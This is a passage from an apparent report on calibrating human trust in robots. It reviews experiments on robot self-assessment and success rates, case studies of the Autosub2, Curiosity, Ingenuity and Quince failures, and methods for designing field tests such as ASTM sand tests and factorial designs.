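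Participants' estimates of the drone's ability changed less between searching and mapping, which both required photographs in bad weather, than between searching and firefighting. Their estimates of its appetite for risk changed less between searching and firefighting, because both involved a choice between safer and riskier targets. Participants' decisions to take over depended on both estimates, especially on whether the drone's appetite for risk matched their own. Overall trust alone predicted these decisions less well. An operator might therefore take over from a robot that would have succeeded, only because it was pursuing the wrong goal.

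People found it hard to judge a type of drone that had poor abilities but made cautious choices. Of those who thought they were working with a robot, 32.5% mistook it for a highly capable one, as did 62.5% of those who thought a person was flying it. Xie and colleagues suggest that its safe choices gave it more successes. A field robot that avoids difficult ground could earn undeserved trust in the same way, unless the operator considers how hard its tasks were.

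### When the robot reports its own chances

A robot could speed up calibration by telling the operator how well it expects to do. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) produces this self-assessment from five factors: how the robot has interpreted the task, how good its model of the world is, whether that model is valid for the task, what outcome it can expect, and its past experience. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested only the expected outcome factor.

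Their simulated robot had to cross a grid to reach a goal. Obstacles blocked its path, debris could push it off course, and craters ended the task. The software produced its estimate in four steps:

1. It calculated the best move from every square.
2. It ran the task 100 times in simulation with those moves. Each run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost 1 for every move.
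3. It compared the results above a minimum acceptable score with those below it, counting each result by its size as well as its frequency. Conlon and colleagues set the minimum at 0, but in real operations the user would choose it.
4. It converted the comparison to a scale from −1 to +1 and then to one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good".

Suppose that 90 of the 100 runs reach the goal in 30 moves and score 70 points each, while the other 10 end in a crater after 15 moves and score −115 each. The gains total 6,300 points and the losses 1,150, a ratio of about 5.5 to 1. If 50 runs reached the goal and 50 ended in a crater, the gains would total 3,500 and the losses 5,750, so the losses would outweigh the gains even though the robot succeeded half the time. The label is therefore not a probability of success, and an operator can't check it directly against a success rate.

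Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online, gave them a short lesson and one practice round, and let them switch between driving the robot and leaving it to drive itself. Each participant worked with either a robot that drove well or one that made half its moves at random, and saw either labels that the software had calculated or random labels. Everyone also did some tasks without a label. Participants lost bonus points for failing, giving up and each move they made by hand.

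With the calculated labels, teams failed significantly less often than with no label. People also gave up more tasks when they saw a label, perhaps because it showed that the task was hard. Some of the avoided failures were therefore abandoned tasks rather than successes. In the field, giving up a drive to save the robot may be the right decision, but a team should count abandoned and completed drives separately.

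The labels strongly affected who drove. Participants drove more themselves when the label was "bad" or "very bad", and left more of the driving to the robot when it was "good" or "very good". Conlon and colleagues measured the split by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total, so 30 moves by the robot and 10 by the participant give 0.5.

Trust ratings were slightly higher with calculated labels than without any labels, but the difference was not significant. A robot that drove well received much higher ratings than one that drove badly. This makes sense because a useful warning can change a person's decision about one task without changing their opinion of the robot. The questionnaire alone would not have shown the labels' main benefit.

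### When the robot's estimate is wrong

The most worrying result in the same experiment was that participants tended to follow the random labels whether or not they were accurate. This was understandable, because they had little else to go on before a task began, but it means that a bad self-assessment can mislead an operator as much as a good one can help.

A self-assessment is most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The grid-world robot's simulations followed the same rules as the world it then entered, but a rover's simulated drives can all share one wrong assumption about the soil, as the Mars drivers' simulations can. The software will then report "very good" just where the rover is about to get stuck. The software also can't warn of hazards that the sensors miss, such as the gaps between rocks that worried one of the Subterranean Challenge operators.

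Following such a report can make an operator's forecast much worse. For example, a rover might succeed on sand 40% of the time. An operator who puts its chances at 60% has an average Brier score of 0.28 there (lower is better), which is slightly worse than always saying 50%. If the software reports a 90% chance and the operator adopts that figure, the score rises to 0.49.

FaMSeC includes a factor for the validity of the robot's model, which could warn that conditions no longer match the model, but Conlon and colleagues did not test it. Their calculated labels were probably too favourable for participants whose robots made half their moves at random, because the paper describes simulations that used the good driving rules. The researchers note that an estimate made before a long task can go out of date, and they propose updating it as the robot works.

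A robot's self-assessment helps an operator calibrate trust only where someone has compared it with the robot's actual performance. Until someone has done that on new terrain, the operator should treat a favourable report as a description of the robot's simulation of that terrain.

### What people do with a success rate

A measured success rate does not depend on the robot's model of the world, but people still have to interpret it. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how people interpret success rates for robots run by foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on data from many tasks. Users will ask such robots to do untested tasks, so the researchers wanted to know what information would help.

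The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or failed basic checks. The rest judged 16 kitchen tasks, such as moving a bottle to a refrigerator, that real robot arms had attempted in published research. Before each task, a participant might see an estimated success rate, a likely way of failing, the success rate on a related task, a failure from a related task, or any combination of these. The participant rated the robot and then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the video at random, with the chance of showing a success equal to the robot's real success rate on that task.

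Higher success rates made people more comfortable and more trusting. Most participants found all four kinds of information useful. Descriptions of failures did not increase comfort, but comfort is a poor measure of their value, since a good description might rightly make someone more careful.

Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions of what the robot would do, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. They would have been right more often if they had predicted success every time, because the average success rate across the tasks was about 66%.

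The comparison is a little unfair to the participants because nobody asked them for a yes-or-no prediction. The researchers counted "agree" or "strongly agree" with a statement of confidence as a prediction of success, and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure. A neutral answer is reasonable for a robot with a 60% chance of success, but this method counts it as wrong whenever the robot succeeds. The study shows that success rates move people's confidence in the right direction, but it can't show that their confidence matched the rates.

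When participants gave the highest confidence rating, the average estimated success rate was only about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues see this as a possible sign of miscalibration. The evidence is tentative because "strongly agree" has no agreed numerical meaning. Asking participants for a probability would have settled whether their confidence was miscalibrated.

In this study, the researchers presented measured rates as the robot's own "estimates", so the estimates were more accurate than a real robot's would be. Some participants were wary of them anyway. In their written comments, 31 people preferred real data, 30 preferred estimates, and 19 said that the value of real data depended on how similar the related task was. That is the main difficulty for a field team, because an 80% success rate in a test yard may not hold in the field.

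In a smaller follow-up, 14 people watched a real robot arm repeatedly try to put soup cans on a shelf. They also found all four kinds of information useful, but made no predictions.

### Training the team

Warning people about a machine's weaknesses may steady their trust in it without improving their work. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, trained 30 teams to fly a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photograph targets. Each team had two people who learned the task for the experiment and a third, working for the researchers, who played the part of an autonomous agent.

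Each team received one of three kinds of training. Coordination training got teams used to exchanging information at the right time. Calibration training emphasised the agent's shortcomings. Control training did neither. During the missions, the researchers introduced failures of the automation and of the agent.

Teams with coordination training passed on more information before being asked, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. Teams with calibration training reported that their trust in the agent held up better over time, but they performed no better than the control teams. In the related paper *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues also found that coordination training helped teams overcome failures in the agent's thinking, but they called for further study of how much this training changes communication.

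Trust that falls less after failures is not necessarily better calibrated. People who already expect certain failures have no reason to lower their trust when those failures occur, and this may be what happened. But participants could also have stopped reacting to new evidence. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed to ask participants how often they expected the agent to fail and compare the answers with its actual failure rate.

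The better results from coordination training may have had little to do with trust. A team that exchanges information early can notice a failure sooner and have more time to deal with it, even if all its members misjudge the agent. The study had only 30 teams across three kinds of training, so the lack of a performance benefit from calibration training is weak evidence that it never helps.

### Which results carry over to expert teams

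None of these experiments tested a professional team with the robot it operates for a living.

| Study | Participants | Robot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Yang | 39 novices at the task | Simulated drones | Trust ratings |
| Naderi and colleagues | 30 laboratory volunteers | Real, four-legged | Trust ratings and willingness to delegate again |
| Robinette, Li and colleagues | 26 volunteers new to the robot | Real | Following the robot |
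| Soh and colleagues | 32 people from a university campus | Real household robot, simulated car | Trust ratings |
| Xie and colleagues | 400 people online | Simulated drone | Takeovers and trust ratings |
| Conlon and colleagues | 155 people online | Simulated ground robot | Takeovers, task results and trust ratings |
| Sheidlower and colleagues | 101 people online, 14 in person | Real arms, mostly on video | Confidence ratings, converted to predictions |
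| Johnson and colleagues | 30 teams, each with one confederate | Simulated aircraft | Trust ratings, communication and team performance |

Some conclusions do not depend on who took part in the studies. The formula for long-run trust applies to anyone who gives failures extra weight, and a self-assessment built on a wrong model is wrong for experts too. Experts' trust ratings may also fail to match their behaviour. Conlon and colleagues' participants changed how much they drove while their trust ratings barely moved. In Xie and colleagues' study, people reported more trust in a drone if they thought a person was flying it, but how often they let it act on its own did not increase significantly.

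It is also reasonable to ask experts how much they trust the robot on each task. Soh and colleagues' participants distinguished between kinds of task after only two demonstrations. Operators with years of experience presumably make finer distinctions, so a single trust score would leave out even more of what they know.

The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. An experienced operator often knows why a robot failed, and may lose little trust over a loose cable but a lot over a sensor fault. Guo and Yang's model treats the two failures the same way. Jiang and colleagues' simulator study found that experienced people gave a robot in difficulty more time to recover than novices did, so they may also give a single failure less weight. However, the participants in that study did not report their trust after each success or failure.

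Experts might also resist a bad self-assessment because they have other evidence to compare it with. Or they might follow it more readily after a long run of accurate reports, and then be misled on new terrain. The grid-world experiment can't show which happens, because its participants had no long history with the robot. A field team could test this at an analogue site by asking operators to estimate the probability of success before and after they see the robot's report, on both familiar and unfamiliar ground.

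Training needs a similar test. Rover drivers and search-and-rescue crews already spend months learning their robots' limits, so a short lesson on those limits may add little. Coordination training looks more promising for them because it improved performance and doesn't depend on people knowing little about the robot. But crews that have worked together for years may already exchange information well, which would leave less for the training to improve.

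## Which failures surprised experienced teams?

Most of the failures that surprised experienced teams happened in conditions that their tests had left out or only partly covered. Official investigators or the teams themselves have documented four cases well: the loss of the submersible Autosub2, the damage to the Curiosity rover's wheels, the crash of the Ingenuity helicopter on Mars, and the stranding of the robot Quince in the Fukushima nuclear plant. Only the wheel damage is a clear case of overtrust. Before launch, the wheels' designers had published what they expected, so the later damage can be compared with it.

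A failure by itself is not evidence of overtrust. A robot may meet a condition that nobody tested, or a part may break in conditions the team knew well. A team may also take a robot past a known limit, or accept a reasonable risk and have the robot fail. In those cases, the team may have judged the robot's chances correctly.

### Autosub2 under the Fimbul ice shelf

In February 2005, a team from the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton took Autosub2, the predecessor of Autosub3, to Antarctica to survey the sea beneath a floating ice shelf. Sea ice blocked the way to their preferred site, so they went to the Fimbul ice shelf, where earlier soundings had shown the shape of the cavity beneath it. Nicholls's *JR097 Cruise Report* describes in detail what followed.

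The team began with four trials of Autosub2 in open water. On the first, they loaded the wrong version of the mission script, and the vehicle headed north until a timer ended the run. On the next two, it controlled its height above the seabed poorly, and the engineers changed the software after each. The fourth trial went well. On 13 February, Autosub2 travelled about 25 km under the ice, turned round and came back.

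Three days later, the team sent the vehicle in again on a different course. While it circled near the launch point, they checked its depth, battery, leak sensor and controls by acoustic link. Everything seemed normal, and they followed it for the first 2 km under the ice before using the ship for other work. When they listened again, six hours after the start, the emergency beacon was sounding every minute instead of every ten, a sign that the vehicle had aborted its mission. It had stopped about 15 km inside the cavity, close to its planned track.

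The vehicle could not surface because more than 200 metres of ice lay above it. The team had not tested whether it would survive a fault under the ice. The open-water trials could show how it coped with faults only where surfacing was safe, and the mission on 13 February showed only that it could make the trip when nothing went wrong. The team could hardly have rehearsed a fault inside the cavity without risking the vehicle.

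*Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) concluded that a technical failure caused the loss. Nobody could recover the vehicle to examine it, so the board of inquiry estimated how likely each explanation was. It considered an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. It put a 52% chance on a fault introduced during manufacture or assembly, 25% on one introduced during maintenance, 14% on design, 7% on operations and 1% on outside causes. It advised particular care with electrical connectors and wiring because the vehicle had so many.

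These percentages are expert opinions, not counts of faults. Griffiths and Trembanis report that the inquiry's experts had to agree on a single judgement in a meeting, a method that can lead to groupthink. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but the team still learned a practical lesson from the ranking, because the experts assigned more than three-quarters of the probability to how people had built and maintained the vehicle.

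The board accepted that the developers had followed sound engineering practice, but it found "a major management weakness" because they had no formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk when making design decisions. Its key recommendations included a risk management strategy suited to the group and a reliability analysis before each future Autosub campaign. This work led to the expert elicitation for Autosub3.

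Griffiths and his colleagues had published a statistical analysis of Autosub2's reliability in 2003, before a campaign under sea ice. The analysis treated every past fault as either certain to cause a loss or certain not to, so it could not represent a fault that would probably be harmless.

### Curiosity's wheels

Four years before Curiosity landed, two of its engineers, Haggart and Waydo (2008), concluded in *The Mobility System Wheel Design for NASA's Mars Science Laboratory Mission* that its wheels could serve as landing gear and still be strong enough to drive on for the rest of the mission. The wheels had to absorb the impact of landing but also be light, so to save weight the designers made the skin between the treads 0.75 mm thick, as thin as ordinary machining allowed.

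The engineers tested a prototype with three-eighths of the rover's mass, so that it weighed about as much on Earth as the rover would on Mars. More than 50 simulated landings tore the skin in many places, but the prototype then drove with no loss of performance or further tearing. To study wear over the rover's lifetime, the engineers ran a single wheel on a track with imitation Martian soil and rock.

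The Curiosity rover landed in August 2012. In October 2013, pictures showed a puncture in its left front wheel. NASA's *Premature Wear of the MSL Wheels*, an entry in the agency's collection of lessons learned, records that this raised no concern because the team expected some wear. Less than eight weeks later, the same wheel had a rip larger than any damage seen in testing. The rover had driven only 4.4 km toward the mission's goal of at least 20 km.

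The tests had lacked two conditions, one of which was the kind of rock Curiosity was crossing. Wind had sharpened the stones, and they were fixed in the bedrock, so they pierced the wheels instead of shifting under them. In Business Insider's *NASA Engineer*, project manager Jim Erickson compared the terrain to "a bed of nails" and said the team had not assumed the rover would drive on such ground.

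The other was the force from the rest of the rover. All six wheels turned at the same speed. If a front wheel caught on a rock, the others kept driving, and the suspension arm pressed the trapped wheel down with much more force than its normal share of the rover's weight. The prototype had all six wheels, but the lifetime test used only one, so no other wheels were pushing it.

The engineers' failure to anticipate the sharp rocks is easier to excuse than their failure to anticipate the extra force on Curiosity's wheels. Rankin, Patel and colleagues (2022) note in *Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage* that earlier rovers had not met pointed, embedded rocks at their landing sites. The extra force came from Curiosity's own suspension, and engineers could have measured it on Earth. NASA likewise concludes that the project did not follow JPL's rule to "test as you fly". It adds that rocks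 sharp enough to pierce the wheels' skin occur naturally on Earth.

The team responded by choosing softer ground and sometimes driving backward, which reduces the load on the front wheels. In 2017, it also installed software that adjusts the speed of each wheel to the terrain. According to PetaPixel's *There's an Even Larger Hole in the Wheel of NASA's Mars Curiosity* (2026), the software cut the force on the front wheels by 20%. *Rimmed Wheel Performance on the Mars Science Laboratory Scarecrow Rover* reports that Curiosity had used the software for more than 99% of the distance driven since its installation.

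By August 2021, the rover had driven 26.3 km, well past its goal, and its left middle wheel had three broken treads. Before any treads broke on Mars, tests on Earth had given the team a way to interpret such damage. JPL's *Routine Inspection of Rover Wheel Wear and Tear* explains that a wheel with three broken treads has used about 60% of its useful distance. By that rule, the wheel should last roughly 40 km in all, twice the original goal. For Perseverance, engineers made the wheel skin more than twice as thick, and the team saw no damage in the first eight months.

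### Ingenuity's last flights

JPL designed Ingenuity, a small helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance, to make up to five test flights in 30 days, but it made 72 in almost three years. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) explains that a downward-facing camera tracked pebbles and other features so that the software could estimate the helicopter's speed. The designers had assumed flat ground with plenty of texture.

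By the end of 2023, the helicopter had reached steep sand ripples with few features for its navigation system to track. SpaceNews reported that Travis Brown, the helicopter's chief engineer, told a scientific meeting that the system was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, though still within the range of earlier flights. On Flight 71, the trouble caused an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down while moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed it was designed for, but showed no sign of damage.

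Twelve days later, the controllers ordered a short vertical hop, which the Christian Science Monitor's *'The little helicopter that could'* describes as a way to find out where the helicopter was. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres and took pictures, but about 20 seconds after take-off its navigation system ran out of features to track. It landed hard on a slope, and all four rotor blades broke.

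The hop was cautious because the helicopter did not have to travel. But it still had to land on the same kind of sand, and Flight 71 had gone wrong during landing. Leaving the helicopter on the ground would have preserved it, but it had finished its planned job long before, so the team had less to lose than the Autosub2 team did.

The missing condition was probably texture on the ground, but the investigators can't be certain because they had only limited data and pictures taken afterwards. They came from JPL, which built the helicopter, and AeroVironment, which supplied major parts. SpaceNews reports that they could not rule out fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71, either of which might have weakened the blades enough to break just before the landing and contribute to the crash.

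### Quince at Fukushima

Quince was a tracked rescue robot that could climb stairs. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, its developers prepared it to inspect the damaged reactor buildings. They tested its radio at a similar plant and found that the signal would be unreliable inside. *Emergency response to the nuclear accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants using mobile rescue robots* reports that they then fitted a communication cable, while operators from TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, trained in a laboratory.

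The robot's sixth mission was a radiation survey of the unit 2 reactor building on 20 October 2011. On the way back, the robot's cable snagged, stranding it on the third floor. Nuclear Engineering International gives the dose rate there as 40 millisieverts an hour. A person would have reached 50 millisieverts, Japan's ordinary limit for a nuclear worker in any one year, in an hour and a quarter, which was a good reason to accept a considerable risk to a robot.

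The radio tests had revealed a weakness, but the cable used to solve it created a new hazard. A robot has to bring its cable back around every corner and staircase it has passed, so the return can be harder than the way in. Quince reached the upper floors but got caught on the way down. A test that ended when the robot reached its target would not have shown this problem.

The changes to later robots also suggest that cable handling was the weak point. TEPCO (2016) lists automatic cable winding and a backup radio link among the lessons from the site, and Asama (2024) recommends combining wired and wireless communication. Modern Power Systems' *Fukushima unit 2 undergoes survey by robot* reports that a later robot reached the fifth floor of the same building in 2012.

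TEPCO lost another robot at the plant in April 2015, when operators lost control of a snake-like machine inside a reactor after it had inspected 14 of 18 planned points. The company gave up on recovering it and cut its cables. International Business Times' *Hitachi GE robot snake in Fukushima Daiichi* quotes TEPCO calling the mission "an unprecedented experiment" that had produced crucial data.

### Which cases show overtrust?

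What caused a failure is a separate question from whether the team took a reasonable risk. A component fault can end a mission even when the risk was reasonable, so one case may belong under more than one heading.

| Robot | Condition in which it failed | Kind of surprise | Evidence of overtrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autosub2 | A fault under thick ice | Probably a component fault, on a mission known to be risky | Not established |
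| Curiosity | Sharp, fixed rocks, with other wheels pushing | Untested condition | Yes, about wear on such ground |
| Ingenuity | Steep sand with few features | Known limit exceeded | Weak, because the team had seen the trouble |
| Quince | Return journey with a trailing cable | Probably an untested condition | Not established |
| Snake-like robot | Inside a damaged reactor | Reasonable gamble | None |

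We can't tell from the loss alone whether the Autosub2 team overtrusted the vehicle, because we would also need to know how likely they thought a loss was. If the true chance was 20% and they had estimated 1%, they overtrusted the vehicle badly, but if they had estimated 20%, the loss was bad luck.

Fazackerley (2005), in *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'*, wrote that the vehicle "had always come back before", but only one of those returns had been from beneath an Antarctic ice shelf. Relying on the whole record would have led an operator to overtrust the vehicle under the ice, but that single trip would have provided very little evidence on its own. The published accounts don't show which of these the team relied on.

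The evidence about Curiosity is better because it includes what the engineers expected, what they measured and the kind of ground involved. They expected the wheels to withstand driving for the whole mission, but the damage on sharp bedrock was worse than anything in their tests. This was a failure of discrimination as much as of calibration, because the team had not known how much worse the wheels would do on sharp stones fixed in place than on sand and loose rocks, which they handled well.

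Ingenuity's controllers, by contrast, had just seen the helicopter fail on that ground and chose a much shorter flight, which suggests they had already lowered their expectations. They may still have been too optimistic about the landing, but the crash alone doesn't show that they were.

### Why warnings look clear afterwards

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Readers of accident reports have the same problem, because the reports include every odd reading and leave out thousands of ordinary ones.

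Before Autosub2's last mission, for example, the team noticed that the stern plane, the fin that controls the vehicle's pitch, was at an angle of nearly 11 degrees, a little high but within normal limits. They waited for the angle to come down, and sent the vehicle in after a second check showed about 4 degrees. The board thought the failure most likely came from an error in manufacture or assembly, though the first reading looks ominous in hindsight.

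The wrong mission script and the poor height control, which may also look like warnings, both came before the successful mission on 13 February too. An odd event is a useful warning only if it is more common before failures than before successes, and an inquiry into one loss can't show this.

Curiosity's engineers had a more obvious warning. Rankin, Patel and colleagues report that cracks had appeared in the wheels of a test rover before launch. The operations team took the cracks seriously enough to photograph the wheels early in the mission. However, the landing tests had shown that a wheel with torn skin could still drive well, which probably made the first puncture on Mars seem less worrying. The tests had correctly shown that a few holes did not matter, but they had not shown how quickly new ones would form.

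Accounts written close to the event help correct for hindsight. Lakdawalla (2014), writing about the wheels during the investigation, admitted she had at first dismissed people's worries because the mission team seemed unconcerned. Her account supports NASA's later statement that the first puncture caused no alarm. It also shows that an outsider's trust in a robot can depend on how confident the team seems.

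On Flight 71, the helicopter survived a landing at five times its design speed. An operator could reasonably have concluded either that it was tougher than expected or that it was likely to land badly again. The second conclusion looks like foresight only because the next flight also ended in a bad landing.

### Quiet successes and long lives

Failures are reported more fully than successes, so nobody can use a count of case reports to work out how often experienced teams are surprised. Figures that Griffiths and Trembanis collected on underwater vehicles show how misleading such a count would be. They believed that none of about 150 vehicles made by Hydroid had been lost. Eight of the first ten Seagliders, which are small underwater gliders, were lost, as were two of the next twelve.

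These figures came from private communications with people who knew the vehicles. Griffiths and Trembanis had no public record to use even for the lost Seagliders, which were expensive failures. They argue that teams should report both faults and losses openly, because experts judge risks with less bias when they know which kinds of fault have led to losses.

A robot's planned lifetime is usually a minimum that its team wants to be fairly sure of reaching, not the team's best guess of when the robot will fail. Ingenuity made 14 times as many flights as planned, but that doesn't by itself show the opposite error, that its team was too cautious.

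A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a team wants a 95% chance that a helicopter will complete five flights. If every flight carries the same risk, the risk has to be about 1% per flight, because 0.99⁵ is 0.95. A helicopter with exactly that risk has a 49% chance of completing 71 flights (0.99⁷¹). The team could have judged the risk perfectly and still have had about an even chance of seeing the helicopter last as long as Ingenuity did. (The 95% and the constant risk are assumptions, not JPL's figures.)

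Curiosity's 26 km of driving is equally weak evidence of undertrust, because the team set 20 km as a minimum and changed how it drove the rover after finding the wheel damage. The drives the team turned down would be better evidence. NASA acknowledges that protecting the wheels slows the rover and limits where it can go. Some of the ground the rover now avoids may be safer than the team thinks, as in the hot stove effect.

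## What must a test contain to reveal a robot's limits?

A test can reveal a robot's limits only if the team defines success beforehand and includes conditions in which the robot might fail. Curiosity's engineers tested its wheels carefully, but not on sharp stones fixed in the ground. A team can't test every condition a robot may meet, so it has to choose conditions well and know which ones each kind of test site leaves out.

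### From a belief to a testable claim

Suppose an operator believes that "the rover can cross loose slopes without help". Two colleagues could agree while one pictures a gentle dune and the other a steep crater wall. Each could then say the rover behaved as expected, whatever it did. To make the belief testable, the team has to settle five things before the first attempt.

| Element | What the belief leaves open | A testable version |
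|---|---|---|
| Task | Up, down or across, and how far? | Drive 20 m straight uphill between two marked points |
| Conditions | How steep, how loose, in what light? | A 15-degree slope of dry, freshly raked sand, in daylight, with a working radio link |
| Success criterion | Does a slow or damaged arrival count? | Stop within 1 m of the mark in 15 minutes, able to drive on |
| Permitted help | What counts as help? | None after the start, so any driving command, new waypoint or push makes the attempt a failure |
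| Stopping rule | When does the team give up? | End an attempt if a wheel sinks to its axle or the rover makes no progress for two minutes, and end the series after a number of attempts fixed in advance |

The operator can now give a probability of success, such as 80%, and the team can compare it with the results.

The rule about help needs the most care. Somebody must be free to stop the rover before it rolls over, but if operators can step in whenever they feel nervous, the result will depend on their nerves as well as on the rover. It is better to give the stop button to someone who follows written triggers, such as the sunken wheel, and to record any other takeover separately.

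The stopping rule also matters for the whole series, because a team that keeps testing after a bad morning and stops after a good one will end up with a record that overstates how well the robot performs.

Published capability figures often need further testing. *The European Moon Rover System* (2023) describes a prototype that drove on inclines of up to 25 degrees and over obstacles of up to 30 cm. Testers can use these figures to decide where to begin, but an operator can't tell from a slope angle alone what the rover will do on looser soil or how often it will succeed.

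One test on a 15-degree slope also can't support a belief about loose slopes in general. The team has to state the range it means, such as 5 to 20 degrees on dry sand, and test several points within it.

### Standard tests for response robots

Teams can use published tests as well as their own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has led the development of more than 50 test methods for response robots, the remotely operated machines that emergency services and armies use. ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes them. According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, each method has a procedure, a measure of performance, a definition of a fault and an apparatus that other sites can copy cheaply.

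NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022) lists tests that each measure one ability, including tests for inclined planes, gaps, hurdles, stairs and rails. A full assessment of one robot typically involves more than 20 tests. Separate scores are more useful than an average because a robot that is excellent on stairs but hopeless on sand could have the same average as one that is mediocre on both.

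The sand test is the closest to the rover example. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility* (2017) describes a walled bed of dry, packed sand at least 15 cm deep. It comes in three usual sizes, from 3.6 by 1.2 metres to 14.4 by 4.8 metres, and four traffic cones mark out a figure of eight. The procedure is as follows:

1. The testers record the robot's exact configuration, including its weight, batteries and repair kit, and keep it the same for all the tests they want to compare.
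2. The operator sits where they can neither see nor hear the robot directly, and drives it from one end of the bed to the other and back, turning left and right around the cones.
3. The robot earns one repetition each time it returns to the start, ready to go again.
4. A repetition fails if the robot touches a cone or if anyone has to touch the robot. It is also a fault if anyone tells the operator what the robot is doing, though safety warnings are allowed.
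5. After a fault, the team returns the robot to the start and may make minor repairs with items such as duct tape, but not spare parts. The clock keeps running.

ASTM recommends 30 or more repetitions and suggests a starting threshold of 27 successes in 30. If the robot passes, the testers calculate its average rate of advance by multiplying the number of successful repetitions by the distance credited for each, then dividing by the time taken. For example, a robot that completes 30 repetitions in 25 minutes, with 10 metres credited for each, advances at 12 metres a minute.

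ASTM gives results for five robots on the middle-sized bed. Two robots weighing 5 to 10 kg, one tracked and one wheeled, each covered 25 metres a minute. Two heavier tracked robots, weighing 25 to 30 kg and 75 to 100 kg, covered 14 and 12 metres a minute respectively. No rate is given for the smallest, a wheeled robot under 5 kg, presumably because it did not complete enough repetitions.

The largest robot was up to a metre long and had to turn in a lane 2.4 metres wide, so the cones may have slowed it more than the sand did. The results therefore don't show that heavy robots are bad at crossing sand. ASTM warns that the size of the bed can affect speed, and that no single test indicates a robot's overall mobility.

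The sand also matters. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility* (2024), the current edition, describes playground or masonry sand with an average grain size of 1.2 to 2.4 mm. The 2017 edition specifies coarser grains of about 2.4 to 9.5 mm, which many people would call fine gravel. A buyer should therefore check which edition each robot was tested under before comparing their scores.

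Operator skill is scored separately, as a percentage of the best result achieved by an operator the manufacturer chooses. Someone who completes repetitions at half the chosen operator's rate scores 50%, which falls in the "proficient" band of 40% to 79%. A robot's published score therefore describes its performance with the best available operator, so a team has to measure its own operators before relying on that score.

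Because these methods test a robot together with its operator, our rover team would have to adapt the sand test to check whether the rover can manage without help. It could run the test first with an expert driving, then with the rover driving itself. If the expert succeeds in 28 of 30 trials and the rover alone in only 15, the wheels can handle the sand and the weakness is in the software. The team could also tilt the bed, since ASTM allows testers to combine the sand with its inclined-plane test.

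### Conditions that cause trouble only together

NIST's full assessments vary environmental conditions such as lighting and moisture one at a time. This makes it easy to see what caused a change in performance, but some failures occur only when two or three conditions are combined.

A safety feature that suits one site may cause problems at another. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes two robotic rubbish bins that Bu, Bremers and colleagues deployed in New York plazas, with hidden operators steering them. In early testing, a robot that lost its connection kept carrying out its last command, so the team added a watchdog, a timer that shuts down the motors after one second without a signal. Stopping is clearly right on a flat plaza, but a rover that stopped halfway up a loose slope might dig itself in when it tried to start again.

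A factorial design tests such combinations systematically. With two levels each of slope, soil, light and radio link, there are 16 combinations. A well-chosen half of them, called a fractional factorial design, is enough for a first look:

| Test | Slope | Sand | Light | Radio link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5° | Packed | Day | Steady |
| 2 | 15° | Loose | Day | Steady |
| 3 | 15° | Packed | Dark | Steady |
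| 4 | 15° | Packed | Day | Interrupted |
| 5 | 5° | Loose | Dark | Steady |
| 6 | 5° | Loose | Day | Interrupted |
| 7 | 5° | Packed | Dark | Interrupted |
| 8 | 15° | Loose | Dark | Interrupted |

Suppose the rover gets stuck only when it loses its link on a steep, loose slope. A team that started with test 1 and changed one condition at a time would run five tests, and the rover would pass them all. It would fail test 8 of the factorial design. For any three of the four conditions, the eight tests include every combination once. They will therefore reveal any failure that depends on two or three conditions, provided the failure happens every time those conditions occur together.

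To find out which conditions caused the failure in test 8, the team can repeat it four times, making a different condition easier each time. Suppose the rover still gets stuck in daylight but succeeds when the link is steady, when the slope is gentler and when the sand is packed. Then darkness is not part of the cause, but the other three conditions are. This takes 12 tests in total instead of 16, and the original eight also show the average effect of each condition, because each level of a condition appears in four of them.

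Real failures are less regular. If the rover gets stuck in test 8 only half the time, a single attempt has an even chance of missing the problem, so the team should test each combination several times. They should also rake the sand between attempts and run the tests in random order. Otherwise, packed-down sand or a drained battery could make the later combinations look easier or harder than they are.

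### Searching near the limit

A team learns most about a rover's slope limit by testing near the slope where the outcome is in doubt. It learns very little from tests at 2 degrees, where the rover always succeeds, or at 40 degrees, where it always fails. In the up-and-down method, which explosives researchers developed in the 1940s, the team starts at its best guess of the limit, then makes the slope steeper after each success and gentler after each failure. If the rover succeeds at 14 and 16 degrees but fails at 18, the next attempt is at 16.

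The tests soon concentrate on slopes near the angle at which the rover succeeds half the time, which is much too steep for a mission. Two rovers might both succeed half the time at 16 degrees, while one is reliable up to 14 degrees and the other only up to 8. After finding this angle, the team still has to run repeated tests on gentler slopes to find where the rover is reliable enough to use.

The operator and the robot may also have different limits in mind. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of how people and robots judge terrain, point out that the operator sees incomplete and delayed pictures while the robot uses its own sensors on the spot. They propose several measures of agreement, including one for borderline terrain:

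agreement = 1 − (gap between the two limits / range of limits considered)

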